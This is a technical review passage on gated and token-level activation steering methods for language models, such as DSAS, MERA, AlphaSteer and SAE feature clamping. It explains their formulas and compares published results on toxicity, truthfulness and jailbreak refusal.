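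Testing every token instead of the prompt could also change how well the test works. Lee and colleagues built their condition vectors from averages over whole prompts and searched for thresholds that separate one set of prompts from another. A single token in the middle of an answer is a different kind of input, so a threshold that works on prompts may trigger steering far too often or hardly at all.

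## Setting the strength at every token with a classifier

Several methods replace CAST's yes-or-no test with a small function that runs at every token and returns a graded steering strength. Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering (DSAS), from Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, supplies only this function, so it can be added to whatever steering method is already in use.

### Three sets of examples and one classifier per layer

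Most steering methods learn from a source set, which shows the behaviour to remove, and a target set, which shows the behaviour to put in its place. DSAS adds a control set of text that steering should leave alone. The target examples can double as the control set if the target is broad, such as any inoffensive text. They can't if it is narrow, such as a list of refusal phrases, because a classifier that has only learned to tell toxic sentences from refusals has no basis for judging text that is neither, such as a bedtime story. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues therefore train the classifier on source against control, and use the target set only to build the steering intervention.

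For each layer, they average the token activations of each source and control sentence into one vector. They use averages because the labels apply to whole sentences, and a toxic sentence may well begin with harmless words. They then reduce each average to five components with PCA and fit a logistic classifier to those components.

The reduction guards against overfitting, since a linear classifier with thousands of inputs and only 64 examples can separate almost any two groups by chance. On the toxicity data, though, the classifiers were about as accurate without it. The clearer benefit was faster training, by a factor of 40 on Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 57 on Gemma 2 2B.

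Both steps are linear, so at run time they collapse into a single dot product:

$$g = \text{sigmoid}(\theta \cdot h + b)$$

The new activation lies between the original and the steered one:

$$h' = (1 - g) \, h + g \, T(h)$$

Here $T(h)$ is the activation the steering method would produce by itself. When the method adds a vector, $T(h) = h + \alpha v$ and the formula reduces to $h' = h + g \alpha v$. The longer form also covers methods that do more than add a vector, such as LinEAS, which scales and shifts each coordinate of the activation separately.

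Suppose three tokens have classifier scores of −3, 0 and 2. The sigmoid turns these into gates of 0.047, 0.50 and 0.88, so at strength 2 the pushes are 0.09, 1.00 and 1.76 times the steering vector. The gate is never exactly zero, and a token with a score of 0, meaning a classifier probability of 0.5, still gets as large a push as it would from uniform steering at strength 1.

Each steered layer has its own classifier, so a token's gate can differ from layer to layer. The later classifiers read activations that earlier layers have already steered. If the early steering moved a token away from the source examples, the token gets lower scores at later layers and is steered less there. Adding the gate made generation 2% to 6% slower than using the same vector without it.

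### Training the gate and the push together

The gate can also be trained together with the steering map. LinEAS trains its maps for all layers jointly, using a loss that falls as the steered source activations become more like the target activations. When Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues added gates and trained everything on that loss, the gates settled near 1 for all inputs, which made the steering uniform again. The loss measures only what happens to source examples, so it does not penalize steering a harmless sentence.

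They fixed this with a penalty on any change to the control examples. With $\bar{h}_i$ as the average activation of control sentence $i$ before steering and $\bar{h}'_i$ as the average after it, the total loss is

$$L = L_{\text{source} \to \text{target}} + \gamma \sum_{\text{layers}} \frac{1}{n} \sum_i |\bar{h}'_i - \bar{h}_i|^2$$

The gates now reduce the loss by opening on source text and closing on control text. The result isn't very sensitive to the penalty weight $\gamma$. On Qwen 2.5 1.5B, values from 0.02 to 10 all gave toxicity between 12.2% and 13.3%. At 50, the penalty dominated the loss, and toxicity rose to 23.1%, close to the unsteered 25.5%, while perplexity and MMLU returned to their original values.

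The joint version can also replace the sigmoid with a ReLU, which returns 0 for every negative score, so the gate can close fully. The sigmoid gave the lowest toxicity on Gemma 2 2B but didn't improve the overall trade-off on Qwen 2.5 7B, where the ReLU did about as well as a separately trained gate.

### Toxicity under a limit on side effects

The main experiment used 32 toxic sentences as the source set, 32 non-toxic ones as the target set and another 32 non-toxic ones as the control set. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues then gave the steered models prompts designed to elicit toxic text and scored the completions with a separate toxicity classifier. They measured side effects by the models' perplexity on 20,000 Wikipedia sentences and accuracy on MMLU.

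They compared DSAS with CAST and with MERA, a method that computes the smallest push needed to cross a classifier's threshold (Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues, 2025, *To Steer or Not to Steer?*). For each method, the table gives the lowest toxicity reached with perplexity within 5% and MMLU within 3% of the unsteered model. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Toxicity, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Toxicity, Gemma 2 2B | Toxicity, Qwen 2.5 7B | MMLU, Qwen 2.5 7B |
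|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 | 74.2 |
| CAST | 11.5 | 14.1 | 11.1 | 74.3 |
| MERA | 13.2 | 4.6 | 15.3 | 72.1 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 | 73.1 |
| Contrastive activation addition + DSAS | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 | 73.0 |
| Inference-time intervention | 16.5 | 7.0 | 18.8 | 72.7 |
| Inference-time intervention + DSAS | 11.8 | 3.2 | 13.8 | 72.7 |
| LinEAS | 9.8 | 6.5 | 15.6 | 73.6 |
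| LinEAS + DSAS | 4.0 | 2.3 | 12.8 | 73.8 |
| LinEAS + joint gate (ReLU) | 5.2 | 1.6 | 12.9 | 74.2 |
| LinEAS + joint gate (sigmoid) | 6.1 | 0.9 | 14.8 | 73.6 |

On Qwen 2.5 7B, contrastive activation addition reduced toxicity from 29.4% to 14.2%, and adding the DSAS gate lowered it to 9.8%. DSAS reduced toxicity for every steering method on all three models. AlphaSteer, which learns a matrix instead of a single gate per layer, did worse than contrastive activation addition with DSAS on every model.

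The limits only cap the damage, so two methods can meet them while doing different amounts of it. On Gemma 2 2B, adding the gate to LinEAS cut toxicity from 6.5% to 2.3% but raised perplexity from 14.8 to 15.5, so part of that gain came from accepting more side effects. Full sweeps of the strength, measured on MMLU and perplexity, avoid this problem, and the gated versions do better in them too.

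On Qwen 2.5 7B, CAST reached 11.1% toxicity with no loss on MMLU, while the gated contrastive vector reached 9.8% but lost 1.2 points. An operator who cares most about exam-style questions might therefore prefer CAST. On Gemma 2 2B, CAST's gate stayed closed on most toxic prompts, so it had few side effects but also reduced toxicity very little.

The gate should be nearly closed on Wikipedia sentences and exam questions, so neither measure shows what happens to a response that the gate does steer. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues give some idea of this in a small demonstration, with sentences about bananas as the source set and refusals as the target set. After the opening of a story about an old man, uniform contrastive steering produced computer code, while the gated version, at twice the strength, continued the story. After a prompt about a monkey that loves bananas, the gated version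 dropped the bananas but produced garbled text about files and numbers instead of a refusal. Garbled text would also score well on toxicity, and the main experiment didn't test whether the steered completions made sense.

A gate also can't fix steering that is much too destructive. The researchers tried three steering methods at four points inside the layers of two models, at strength 1 without the gate and strength 2 with it. They counted 18 of the 24 comparisons as clear improvements and five as inconclusive. In the remaining comparison, they added the contrastive vector to the feed-forward output of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, and perplexity passed 100 and MMLU fell below chance with or without the gate.

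### From sentence averages to single tokens

DSAS trains its classifier on sentence averages and then applies it to single tokens. The linear score of a sentence's average is the average of its tokens' scores, but this doesn't hold after the sigmoid turns scores into gates. Suppose a harmless sentence has three tokens with scores of 1, −4 and −6. The average score is −3, which gives a gate of about 0.05. The individual tokens have gates of 0.73, 0.02 and 0.002, which average 0.25. The sentence therefore gets about five times as much steering as it would with a gate computed from its average score, and nearly all of it falls on the first token.

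A classifier that works well on averages may still steer many harmless tokens. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues report that their gate is well calibrated. Among comments with a gate near 0.7, about 70% were toxic, and the gate value typically differed from the share of toxic comments by 2.5 to 4.9 percentage points. But they measured this on the averages of 600 comments, so the result doesn't show whether the gate is also well calibrated on individual tokens.

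They did test single tokens in another way, using 2,000 online posts in which people had marked the toxic passages. Within toxic posts, the gate ranked a marked token above an unmarked one 70% to 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It beat chance even though its classifier never saw a token-level label, but it still put many tokens in the wrong order. In an image model, where the aim was to blur only pictures of bananas, DSAS mostly picked the right pictures but usually failed to confine the blur to the banana.

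To limit side effects, a gate has to give harmless tokens much lower values than toxic ones. The researchers argue that it only has to rank tokens correctly, because the operator can adjust the overall strength. But gates of 0.9 for a toxic token and 0.8 for a harmless one produce the same ranking as gates of 0.9 and 0.1, and they push the harmless token eight times as hard.

Averaging also affects how large the strength should be. In LinEAS, a strength of 1 is meant to move the activations fully to the target distribution, yet DSAS worked better above 1. A toxic sentence contains many ordinary words, so the gap between average toxic and non-toxic sentences is smaller than the gap between toxic and non-toxic tokens. On Gemma 2 2B, the token gap was 2.84 times as large, which the researchers give as a reason to raise the strength. However, they counted tokens with gate scores above 0.75 as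 toxic and those below 0.25 as non-toxic. Selecting the extremes would widen the gap even if the gate were only partly right, so 2.84 is probably too high.

### When the classifier has learned nothing

If a layer holds no usable information about toxicity, a logistic classifier trained on balanced sets should return about 0.5 for every input. The steering then becomes $h' = h + 0.5 \alpha v$, which is uniform steering at half strength. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues tested this case by adding noise to the training activations. As the noise grew, the trade-off between toxicity and side effects approached that of ungated contrastive steering at roughly half the strength. They call this a safe fallback because steering with a useless gate is no worse than steering without one.

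This fallback is safe only compared with uniform steering. An operator who chose strength 2 expecting the gate to be closed most of the time would instead be steering every token at strength 1, with all the side effects the gate was meant to prevent. For inputs in the control set, the safe fallback is not to steer.

DSAS has two options that work this way. One skips every layer whose classifier falls below a chosen accuracy, which was 75% in the banana demonstration. The other multiplies the gate by

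$$\pi = \max(0, \, 2A - 1)$$

where $A$ is the classifier's accuracy on held-out examples. At 50% accuracy the multiplier is 0 and the layer does nothing. At 75% it is one half. In the toxicity experiment on Qwen 2.5 1.5B, this version gave much the same trade-off as the ordinary gate once the operator raised the strength to compensate, so the protection seems to cost little. The main results don't use either option.

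Noise also produces a mild kind of failure, in which the classifier is ignorant and its scores show it. A classifier can instead be confidently wrong about text that resembles neither of its training sets. Dalili and colleagues met this problem in COBRAS, which sets its token-level factor from two scores, one for resemblance to undesired examples and one for desired examples:

$$s = \frac{\text{undesired}}{\text{undesired} + \text{desired}}$$

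With scores of 0.002 and 0.001, $s$ is 0.67, so steering is strong even though the scores show almost no resemblance to anything. COBRAS therefore also needs its familiarity gate. DSAS has no such check, so its protection for unfamiliar text depends on how well a few dozen control sentences represent everything that steering should leave alone.

### How far to push

A DSAS gate reflects how much a token looks like the source examples, but not how far the token would have to move to stop looking like them. MERA computes that distance. Hedström and colleagues designed it to correct wrong answers. They train a linear probe $w$ to predict the model's error, which is 1 minus the probability it gives to the correct answer. Then they look for the shortest vector $v$ that brings the predicted error down to a threshold $\tau$:

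$$\min_v |v|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \cdot (h + v) \le \tau$$

Any movement at right angles to $w$ would make $v$ longer without changing the prediction, so the answer lies along $w$:

$$v = \frac{\tau - w \cdot h}{|w|^2} \, w \quad \text{if } w \cdot h > \tau, \qquad v = 0 \quad \text{otherwise}$$

For example, let $w = (0.3, 0.4)$, so that $|w|^2 = 0.25$, and suppose the predicted error is 0.8 and the threshold is 0.3. The multiplier is $(0.3 - 0.8)/0.25 = -2$, the push is $(-0.6, -0.8)$, and the predicted error falls to exactly 0.3. The paper also gives the multiplier as a maximum with zero, but that version has the wrong sign and would steer only the activations that need no correction, so implementations should use the form shown here.

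MERA's push is exactly zero below the threshold, whereas a sigmoid would still apply a small push. Above the threshold, MERA's push grows in proportion to the excess, while the DSAS push levels off at $\alpha$ times the vector. MERA therefore corrects activations far beyond the threshold more strongly, but a probe that badly overestimates the error can cause a very large push.

To choose $\tau$, Hedström and colleagues try ten values on a set of labelled calibration examples. They accept a value only if it improves accuracy by more than a margin that allows for luck:

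$$b = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2K/\delta)}{2N}}$$

Here $K$ is the number of values tried, $N$ the number of examples and $\delta$ the accepted risk of a false improvement. With $K = 10$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the gain must exceed about 12 percentage points on 250 examples, or 6 points on 1,000. If no value passes, MERA doesn't steer on that task. An uninformative MERA probe should therefore lead to no steering, unlike an uninformative DSAS classifier, which leads to half-strength steering everywhere.

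Hedström and colleagues tested MERA on five classification tasks with six models of 1 to 3 billion parameters and two ways of reading the answer, for 60 results in total. Their score is the share of wrong answers that steering corrects or, if accuracy falls, the share of right answers it loses, counted as a negative. MERA scored above zero in 24 cases, with a best result of 0.87. It scored zero in 34 and −0.01 in the other two. A fixed push along the direction of an ordinary logistic probe scored between 0.88 and −1.00, where −1.00 means that it lost every right answer. Abstention prevented nearly all the harm, but as a result MERA often did nothing, especially on the two sets of MMLU questions.

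The statistical guarantee covers only the task that supplied the calibration examples. Hedström and colleagues warn that MERA may impair other abilities, which they didn't measure. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues add that MERA has no separate control set, so it protects unrelated text only if that text resembles the target examples.

*In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the largest push that keeps an activation within the normal range of examples that already show the desired behaviour. It measures that range by Mahalanobis distance, which scales distance by the examples' spread in each direction, and sets the limit so that 95% of the examples fall inside it.

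In one dimension, suppose the desired examples average 10, the limits are 6 and 14, and the steering vector has length 4. The rule moves an activation at 3 to the upper limit of 14, so the strength is $(14 - 3)/4 = 2.75$. An activation at 12 is already typical of the desired behaviour, but the rule still moves it to 14, with a strength of 0.5. In several dimensions, the method solves a quadratic equation to find where the steering line leaves the region. If the line misses the region, the method stops at the closest approach.

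This rule prevents overshooting, but it doesn't pick out the inputs that need steering. If the desired behaviour were refusal, In-Distribution Steering would push harmless prompts towards refusal along with harmful ones, so it would need a separate gate to exclude the harmless prompts.

Vogels and colleagues compared their method, In-Distribution Steering, with MERA and contrastive activation addition on six models. When the models only had to choose an answer, In-Distribution Steering had a better average score than MERA on five of them. The gap was much larger in free-form text. On a mix of harmful and harmless instructions, MERA scored −1.00 on Llama 3.1 8B with a perplexity of 27.5, while In-Distribution Steering scored 0.86 with a perplexity of 5.4. Much of this gap may come from the setup, because Vogels and colleagues calibrated MERA's threshold on a spam-detection task and reused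 it for every task, although MERA relies on calibration for each task to determine when not to steer.

On the same instructions, contrastive activation addition with a fixed strength of 1 slightly beat In-Distribution Steering on two of the three smallest models and clearly beat it on the third, with lower perplexity each time. It did worse on most of the tests of hallucination and of preference for short-term rewards. But In-Distribution Steering also steered more strongly. On Gemma 2 2B, its average strength was 0.33 on the short-term-reward test and 0.12 on the instructions, compared with 0.08 for the fixed baseline on both. Vogels and colleagues tried only two fixed strengths, and a higher one might have closed some of the gap.

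*Manifold-Guided Attention Steering* learns a small subspace from pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to represent the normal range of attention-head outputs. It treats each head separately and corrects the head's output only when its distance from the subspace exceeds a learned threshold. The correction projects the output back towards the subspace before the error can spread to later steps.

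### How much of the gain comes from the gate

New steering methods often change the vectors as well as the strength, so a better overall result doesn't show that the gate is responsible. Adaptive Activation Steering, or ACT, is a useful case because its developers tested the parts separately. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Activation Steering*, built on inference-time intervention. ACT keeps that method's probes running during generation and sets the push at each selected head to

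$$\alpha \, (1 - p + \beta) \, v$$

where $p$ is the probe's estimate that the activation is truthful. With $\beta = 0$, an activation that scores 0.9 gets a tenth of the full push and one that scores 0.2 gets four fifths. If $\beta$ is positive, some push remains even at a perfect score. The probe learns only from true and false answers, so nothing in its training keeps the push small on text where truthfulness isn't at issue, such as a poem. *PIXEL* (2025) places ACT in a wider family of adaptive methods, some of which take their signal from the meaning of the input instead of a probe.

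ACT also replaces the single truthful direction with several. It groups the training questions by the direction that separates their true and false answers, and gives each group its own probes and vectors. On LLaMA-7B, the main TruthfulQA score was 23.1% without steering. One vector raised it to 27.6% at constant strength and 29.7% at adaptive strength. Several vectors raised it to 40.4% at constant strength and 42.3% at adaptive strength, which is the full method. Adaptive strength added about 2 points, and the extra vectors added about 13.

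Adaptive strength might still reduce side effects, but Wang and colleagues didn't report side effects separately for each part of the method. The full method diverged slightly less from the original model than their baseline that used the same probe directions (0.24 against 0.27). Their automatic judge rated 58.0% of the LLaMA answers steered with ACT as truthful, while human raters accepted 47.9%.

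MAT-Steer learns its gates and vectors together, with one pair for each attribute that the operator wants to improve. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, apply it at a single layer to the tokens of the prompt:

$$h' = h + \sum_t g_t(h) \, v_t, \qquad g_t(h) = \text{sigmoid}(w_t \cdot h + b_t)$$

The method then rescales $h'$ to the length of $h$, so that steering changes only the activation's direction. In a question such as "How has immigration harmed the job market?", the gate for bias should open on "harmed" and stay nearly shut on "the".

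The training loss pulls the steered activations of bad answers towards those of good answers. It compares the two groups as whole distributions, so the researchers don't need a good and a bad answer to the same question. Three penalties shape the result:

- The squared gate values on good answers, which keep the gates nearly closed where no correction is necessary.
- The absolute gate values on bad answers, which limit how many attributes act on one token.
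- The squared cosine between each pair of vectors, which discourages pushes that cancel each other.

The penalty on good answers serves much the same purpose as the control penalty in DSAS, but it protects a narrower range of text because the good answers come from the same datasets as the bad ones. A sigmoid never reaches zero, so the penalty on bad answers can make a gate very small but can't turn it off completely.

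On Llama 3.1 8B, MAT-Steer raised multiple-choice accuracy from 49.9% to 61.9% on TruthfulQA, from 48.1% to 57.6% on a test of toxicity and from 51.8% to 60.3% on a test of social bias. Inference-time intervention reached 52.7%, 52.6% and 53.5% on the same three tests. The loss that aligns bad answers with good ones raised TruthfulQA accuracy to 53.8% when used alone. Adding a single penalty to this loss raised accuracy further, to 55.5% with the penalty on good answers, 56.7% with the penalty on bad answers and 54.4% with the penalty on overlapping vectors. The first two penalties, which restrain the gates, thus improved the intended effect, and each did so by more than the penalty that separates the vectors.

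Nguyen and colleagues also compared MAT-Steer's gates with steering every token, only the last token or a random selection, and concluded that choosing the right tokens matters more than steering fewer of them. The comparison can't support that conclusion as printed. It is labelled Llama 3.1 8B, and its MAT-Steer scores are the ones for Llama, but its unsteered scores are identical to the paper's scores for Qwen 2.5 7B elsewhere. Using the Qwen score for MAT-Steer would widen the gap on TruthfulQA, with MAT-Steer at 64.4% and steering every token at 58.1%. But the score for steering every token matches that of inference-time intervention, which uses different vectors, so the gap would reflect the choice of both tokens and vectors.

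The evidence on side effects is even weaker. To check general ability, Nguyen and colleagues scored free-form answers to TruthfulQA, a benchmark that also supplied training data. They also used one outside test, in which the model has to answer from a passage that contradicts common knowledge. MAT-Steer got 56.9% right, compared with 53.8% for the best competing method, but they gave no score for the unsteered model.

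## Interventions that vanish when the unwanted feature is absent

CAST and DSAS compute a gate and multiply the steering change by it. Some interventions need no separate gate because their formulas already change an activation little or not at all when it lacks the unwanted feature. How much this limits side effects depends on how the formula defines the feature's absence, which may differ from the operator's definition.

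### Removing the component along a direction

The simplest example is directional ablation. Let $u$ be a vector of length 1 that points in the unwanted direction. The dot product $u \cdot h$ measures how much of that direction the activation contains, and ablation subtracts exactly that amount:

$$h' = h - (u \cdot h) \, u$$

If ablation removes the direction $u = (0.6, 0.8)$, the activation $(5, 5)$ contains $0.6 \times 5 + 0.8 \times 5 = 7$ units of $u$, so ablation subtracts $(4.2, 5.6)$ and leaves $(0.8, -0.6)$. The activation $(5, -2.5)$ contains 1 unit and loses only $(0.6, 0.8)$. The activation $(4, -3)$ is at right angles to $u$ and doesn't change.

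The formula uses zero to represent the absence of the feature, which may be the wrong reference point. The activation $(1, -2)$ contains −1 units of the unwanted direction, so ablation moves it *towards* that direction, to $(1.6, -1.2)$. If harmless text contains 3 units on average, ablation shifts a typical harmless token by 3 units, which is close to uniform steering. An operator can reduce this problem by moving activations to the measured harmless average instead of zero, but harmless tokens that differ from the average still change.

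Ablation can only weaken a behaviour that the model already represents, so it can't make a model refuse a jailbreak when the activation contains no refusal feature.

### Clamping a sparse-autoencoder feature

An SAE feature has an encoder, which decides how active the feature is, and a decoder direction $d$, which the SAE uses to rebuild the activation:

$$a = \text{ReLU}(w \cdot h + b)$$

Clamping replaces $a$ with a value chosen by the operator. Clamping to zero removes the feature's contribution:

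$$h' = h - a \, d$$

An inactive feature has $a = 0$, so it causes no change. Suppose the encoder and decoder both use the direction $u$ from the example above, and the bias $b$ is −2. The feature is then active only when an activation contains more than 2 units of $u$.

| Activation | Units of $u$ | After ablation | Feature activation | After clamping to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) | 7 | (0.8, −0.6) | 5 | (2, 1) |
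| (5, −2.5) | 1 | (4.4, −3.3) | 0 | unchanged |
| (4, −3) | 0 | unchanged | 0 | unchanged |
| (1, −2) | −1 | (1.6, −1.2) | 0 | unchanged |

Clamping to zero leaves the last three activations unchanged, but it also removes less from the first. Clamping to any other value has to be limited to tokens where the feature is active. Setting the feature to −3 on every token, for example, would steer the model even where the feature is inactive.

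An SAE reconstructs activations imperfectly, so passing its reconstruction to the next layer changes the activation at every token, whether or not the feature fired. Subtracting $a \, d$ from the original activation avoids this, where $a$ is how strongly the feature fired and $d$ is its decoder direction.

A forum discussion considered whether this counts as conditional steering. Sam Marks had described how Tilde Research used SAE features to detect regular expressions (text-matching patterns) and steer a model away from them while it wrote software tests. In his view, the approach avoided the need for a regular-expression probe, for which good training data was hard to collect, and allowed finer steering with fewer side effects than the baselines.

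One commenter found the smaller side effects unsurprising, because the steering did nothing when the feature was inactive, whereas a prompt is present on every input. Another asked whether clamping a feature to zero is always conditional in this sense. A reply said clamping is even more conditional, since the size of the change also depends on the activation, but that grouping the two is reasonable.

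The first commenter added that much depends on how well the encoder works as a classifier, since clamping changes any harmless text on which the feature fires and has no effect on unwanted text that the encoder misses. SAE training doesn't guarantee a feature that matches the operator's concept. The comparison with ungated baselines also doesn't show whether the benefit came from the SAE's directions or just from the gate. If it came just from the gate, a probe with enough training data might do as well.

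### Detoxification with SAE features

In *Breaking Bad Tokens*, Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025) compared clamping with three forms of steering on GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B. To find toxic features, they ran a list of profane and derogatory terms through each SAE, took the features that fired either most strongly or on the most tokens, and discarded irrelevant ones by hand. Each selection method left three to eight features per layer.

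Clamping set these features to zero. The steering methods instead subtracted a fixed amount $\alpha_f$ of each selected feature's decoder direction:

$$h' = h - \sum_f m_f \, \alpha_f \, d_f$$

With constant steering, $m_f$ is always 1. With per-input steering, it is 1 for the whole sequence if any token activates the feature above a threshold. With per-token steering, it is 1 only at tokens that activate the feature above the threshold. The amount $\alpha_f$ is the feature's highest activation on the SAE's training data, multiplied by a strength between 0.5 and 2.5.

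Steering can therefore change the activations much more than clamping does. If the highest activation in the example were 8, steering at strength 1 would move $(5, 5)$ to $(0.2, -1.4)$, which contains −1 units of $u$, whereas clamping leaves 2 units.

The models continued 1,199 prompts that tend to elicit toxic text, and a classifier scored the continuations for toxicity from 0 to 1. Clamping reduced average toxicity by about 0.14 on GPT-2 and by 0.05 to 0.08 on Gemma. Fine-tuning on pairs of toxic and non-toxic text did better on both models. Constant steering brought GPT-2's toxicity close to zero at the highest strengths, but at strengths of 1.5 and above nearly all its output was incoherent, according to a language model that rated 250 continuations.

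Conditional steering kept more of GPT-2's output at least partly fluent than constant steering did, but it removed less toxicity. Toxicity was 0.05 to 0.12 higher with per-token steering than with per-input steering. On Gemma, both conditional versions reduced toxicity almost as much as constant steering, which brought it to 0.11 at strength 2.5. All the methods mostly preserved Gemma's fluency, so gating had little damage to prevent.

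The methods compared here differ both in their gates and in which features they steer. Constant steering used whichever single feature gave the best result, per-input steering used the most active of the triggered features, and per-token steering used all of them. The general-ability tests covered only clamping and constant steering. Accuracy fell by at most about 6 points on GPT-2 and 2 on Gemma, even though constant steering at the tested strength had made GPT-2's writing incoherent. The small drop is therefore weak evidence that the model was still usable.

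Goyal and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 and found no significant differences, which is plausible because the two features they plotted were inactive on more than 99.5% of tokens. However, their printed formula omits the encoder's bias. Without it, $(5, -2.5)$ in the example would score 1 and trigger steering even though the feature is inactive, so an implementation should test the feature's activation itself.

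A feature that detects toxic words may be a poor tool for preventing them. If it fires only after the model has read a swear word, a per-token gate opens too late to stop that word. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) argues that knowing which texts activate a feature is not enough to choose features for steering. It proposes an output score, which measures how much more likely the related words become when the feature is amplified on a neutral prompt. A feature used both to trigger the intervention and to steer the output needs to activate on the right texts and have a high output score.

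Larger SAEs don't necessarily help, because they may split one broad feature into several narrow ones. Under constant steering, Gemma's toxicity averaged 0.062 higher with a 65,000-feature SAE than with a 16,000-feature one. Adding the split features' directions together cut the gap to 0.01. Constant steering has no gate, so this experiment shows only that splitting weakens the steering effect. A gate that relied on just one narrow feature would presumably also miss some toxic text.

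How SAE steering compares with simpler methods is still disputed. On AxBench, a 2025 steering benchmark, SAEs did worse than a set of simple baselines. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) offers a partial rebuttal, arguing that those results underrate SAEs.

### A learned map that ignores benign prompts

AlphaSteer adds a refusal vector when a prompt looks malicious and adds almost nothing when it looks benign. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, replaced the fixed steering vector with a matrix $\Delta$ that computes the push from the activation:

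$$h' = h + \lambda \, \Delta h$$

One method puts the activations of many benign prompts side by side in a matrix $H_b$ and requires that $\Delta H_b = 0$. Each row of $\Delta$ must then be at right angles to every benign activation. The set of all such vectors is called the null space.

In practice, real activations spread at least slightly in nearly every direction, so an exact null space may be empty or very small. Sheng and colleagues therefore compute $H_b H_b^\top$, find its eigenvectors, and treat the 60% with the smallest eigenvalues as the null space. These are the directions in which benign activations have the least energy. If the columns of $\hat{U}$ are these eigenvectors, the matrix

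$$P = \hat{U} \hat{U}^\top$$

keeps the part of an activation that lies in the approximate null space and deletes the rest. Setting $\Delta = \tilde{\Delta} P$ enforces the constraint, whatever $\tilde{\Delta}$ is. A regression then chooses $\tilde{\Delta}$ so that each malicious activation produces the refusal vector $r$, with a penalty on large entries.

Suppose that every benign activation is a multiple of $(4, -3)$. The null space is then the direction $u = (0.6, 0.8)$ from before. If $(5, 5)$ is the only malicious example and there is no penalty, the result is

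$$\Delta h = \frac{u \cdot h}{7} \, r$$

The malicious activation gets the full refusal vector, $(4, -3)$ gets nothing, and $(5, -2.5)$ gets one seventh of the vector. Like ablation, the map measures how much of a direction is present, but it can add a vector along a different direction from the one it measures.

The full method has the same form. Since the regression has the same target $r$ for every malicious prompt, its solution always reduces to

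$$h' = h + \lambda \, (w \cdot h) \, r$$

for a single vector $w$ in the null space. AlphaSteer is therefore equivalent to a refusal vector multiplied by a linear score that is close to 0 on benign prompts and close to 1 on malicious ones. The score has no threshold and no upper limit, and it can go negative, in which case the model moves away from refusal.

The researchers trained on about 14,000 benign and 2,000 malicious prompts, then tested seven jailbreaks on 100 harmful questions. In the table, the first figure in each pair is the percentage of attacks defeated. It is averaged here from the scores for each attack because the paper's printed averages for Llama don't match those scores. The second figure is a utility score, which averages compliance with harmless prompts that sound dangerous, response quality, and accuracy on two sets of math problems.

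| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 49.4 / 67.1 | 20.6 / 77.6 | 24.7 / 63.8 |
| Refusal vector on every prompt | 100.0 / 29.1 | 100.0 / 19.7 | 99.4 / 2.4 |
| CAST | 83.1 / 30.2 | 67.3 / 30.1 | 73.0 / 25.3 |
| AlphaSteer | 92.7 / 67.3 | 97.3 / 75.9 | 98.1 / 62.4 |

AlphaSteer blocked nearly as many attacks as the uniform refusal vector and lost less than 2 points of utility on every model. CAST's low utility comes largely from scoring zero on both sets of mathematics problems, where its gate opened by mistake.

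The protection depends on how well the benign training prompts cover the benign prompts the model later receives. It can extend to a topic missing from the training prompts. Removing all mathematics from them lowered accuracy on mathematics problems by at most 4 points. But with only 3,000 benign training prompts, Llama's utility score fell from 67.3 to 52.9, and its compliance with harmless but alarming prompts fell from 91.2% to 58.0%.

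Choosing what share of directions to treat as null space also involves a trade-off between stopping attacks and preserving utility. On Llama, treating 10% of directions as null space stopped about 82% of attacks and left utility intact, while treating 99% as null space stopped about 99% of attacks but cut utility to 42.1.

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues argue that AlphaSteer tends to overfit when data are scarce. For activations with $D$ dimensions, its matrix has $D^2$ entries, or nearly 17 million per layer when $D$ is 4,096, while a DSAS gate has about $D$ parameters. They attribute AlphaSteer's poor results in their toxicity experiment to this overfitting. The gap was largest on Qwen 2.5 7B.

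The fitted matrix reduces to one score vector $w$ and the fixed vector $r$, so the parameter count overstates the problem. But a small dataset does make the null space hard to estimate. Thirty-two benign sentences span at most 32 of the 4,096 dimensions, so at least 4,064 would look like null space, and the constraint would protect very little of any new benign text. The toxicity experiment used a few dozen sentences and Sheng and colleagues used thousands of prompts, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other.

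### Gates on single dimensions

The methods so far set how far to move an activation along a direction. GAPS also selects which of the activation's dimensions to move. Fereidouni and colleagues argue that many dimensions carry no information about the unwanted concept, and that others may already be in the desired range before steering.

The offline part of GAPS compares each dimension's values on source examples, which show the unwanted concept, and target examples, which don't. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen source example has a higher value than a randomly chosen target example, so 0.5 means that the dimension doesn't separate them. GAPS keeps dimension $d$ if its AUROC is far enough from 0.5:

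$$m_d^{\text{sep}} = 1 \;\text{ if }\; \left| \text{AUROC}_d - \tfrac{1}{2} \right| > 7 \sigma_0, \qquad \sigma_0 = \sqrt{\frac{N_s + N_t + 1}{12 N_s N_t}}$$

Here $N_s$ and $N_t$ are the numbers of source and target examples, and $\sigma_0$ is how much AUROC would vary by chance. With 700 examples of each kind, the dimension's AUROC must be below 0.39 or above 0.61.

The running part fits one normal distribution to the dimension's source values and another to its target values. At each generation step, it opens the gate if the current value is more likely under the source distribution:

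$$m_d^{\text{post}} = 1 \;\text{ if }\; p(h_d \mid \text{source}) > p(h_d \mid \text{target})$$

If the source values average 2 and the target values average 0, with equal spread, the gate opens above 1. The full update multiplies both tests by a token-level gate $g$ from CAST or DSAS:

$$h'_d = h_d + \alpha \, g(h) \, m_d^{\text{sep}} \, m_d^{\text{post}} \, v_d$$

Fereidouni and colleagues tested this on reducing toxicity and on removing seven concepts, such as clouds and football, from generated text. The table gives each method's best result within the same limits as in the DSAS experiment (5% on perplexity and 3% on MMLU). Toxicity is the percentage of continuations that are toxic, and concept scores are percentages of the score without steering.

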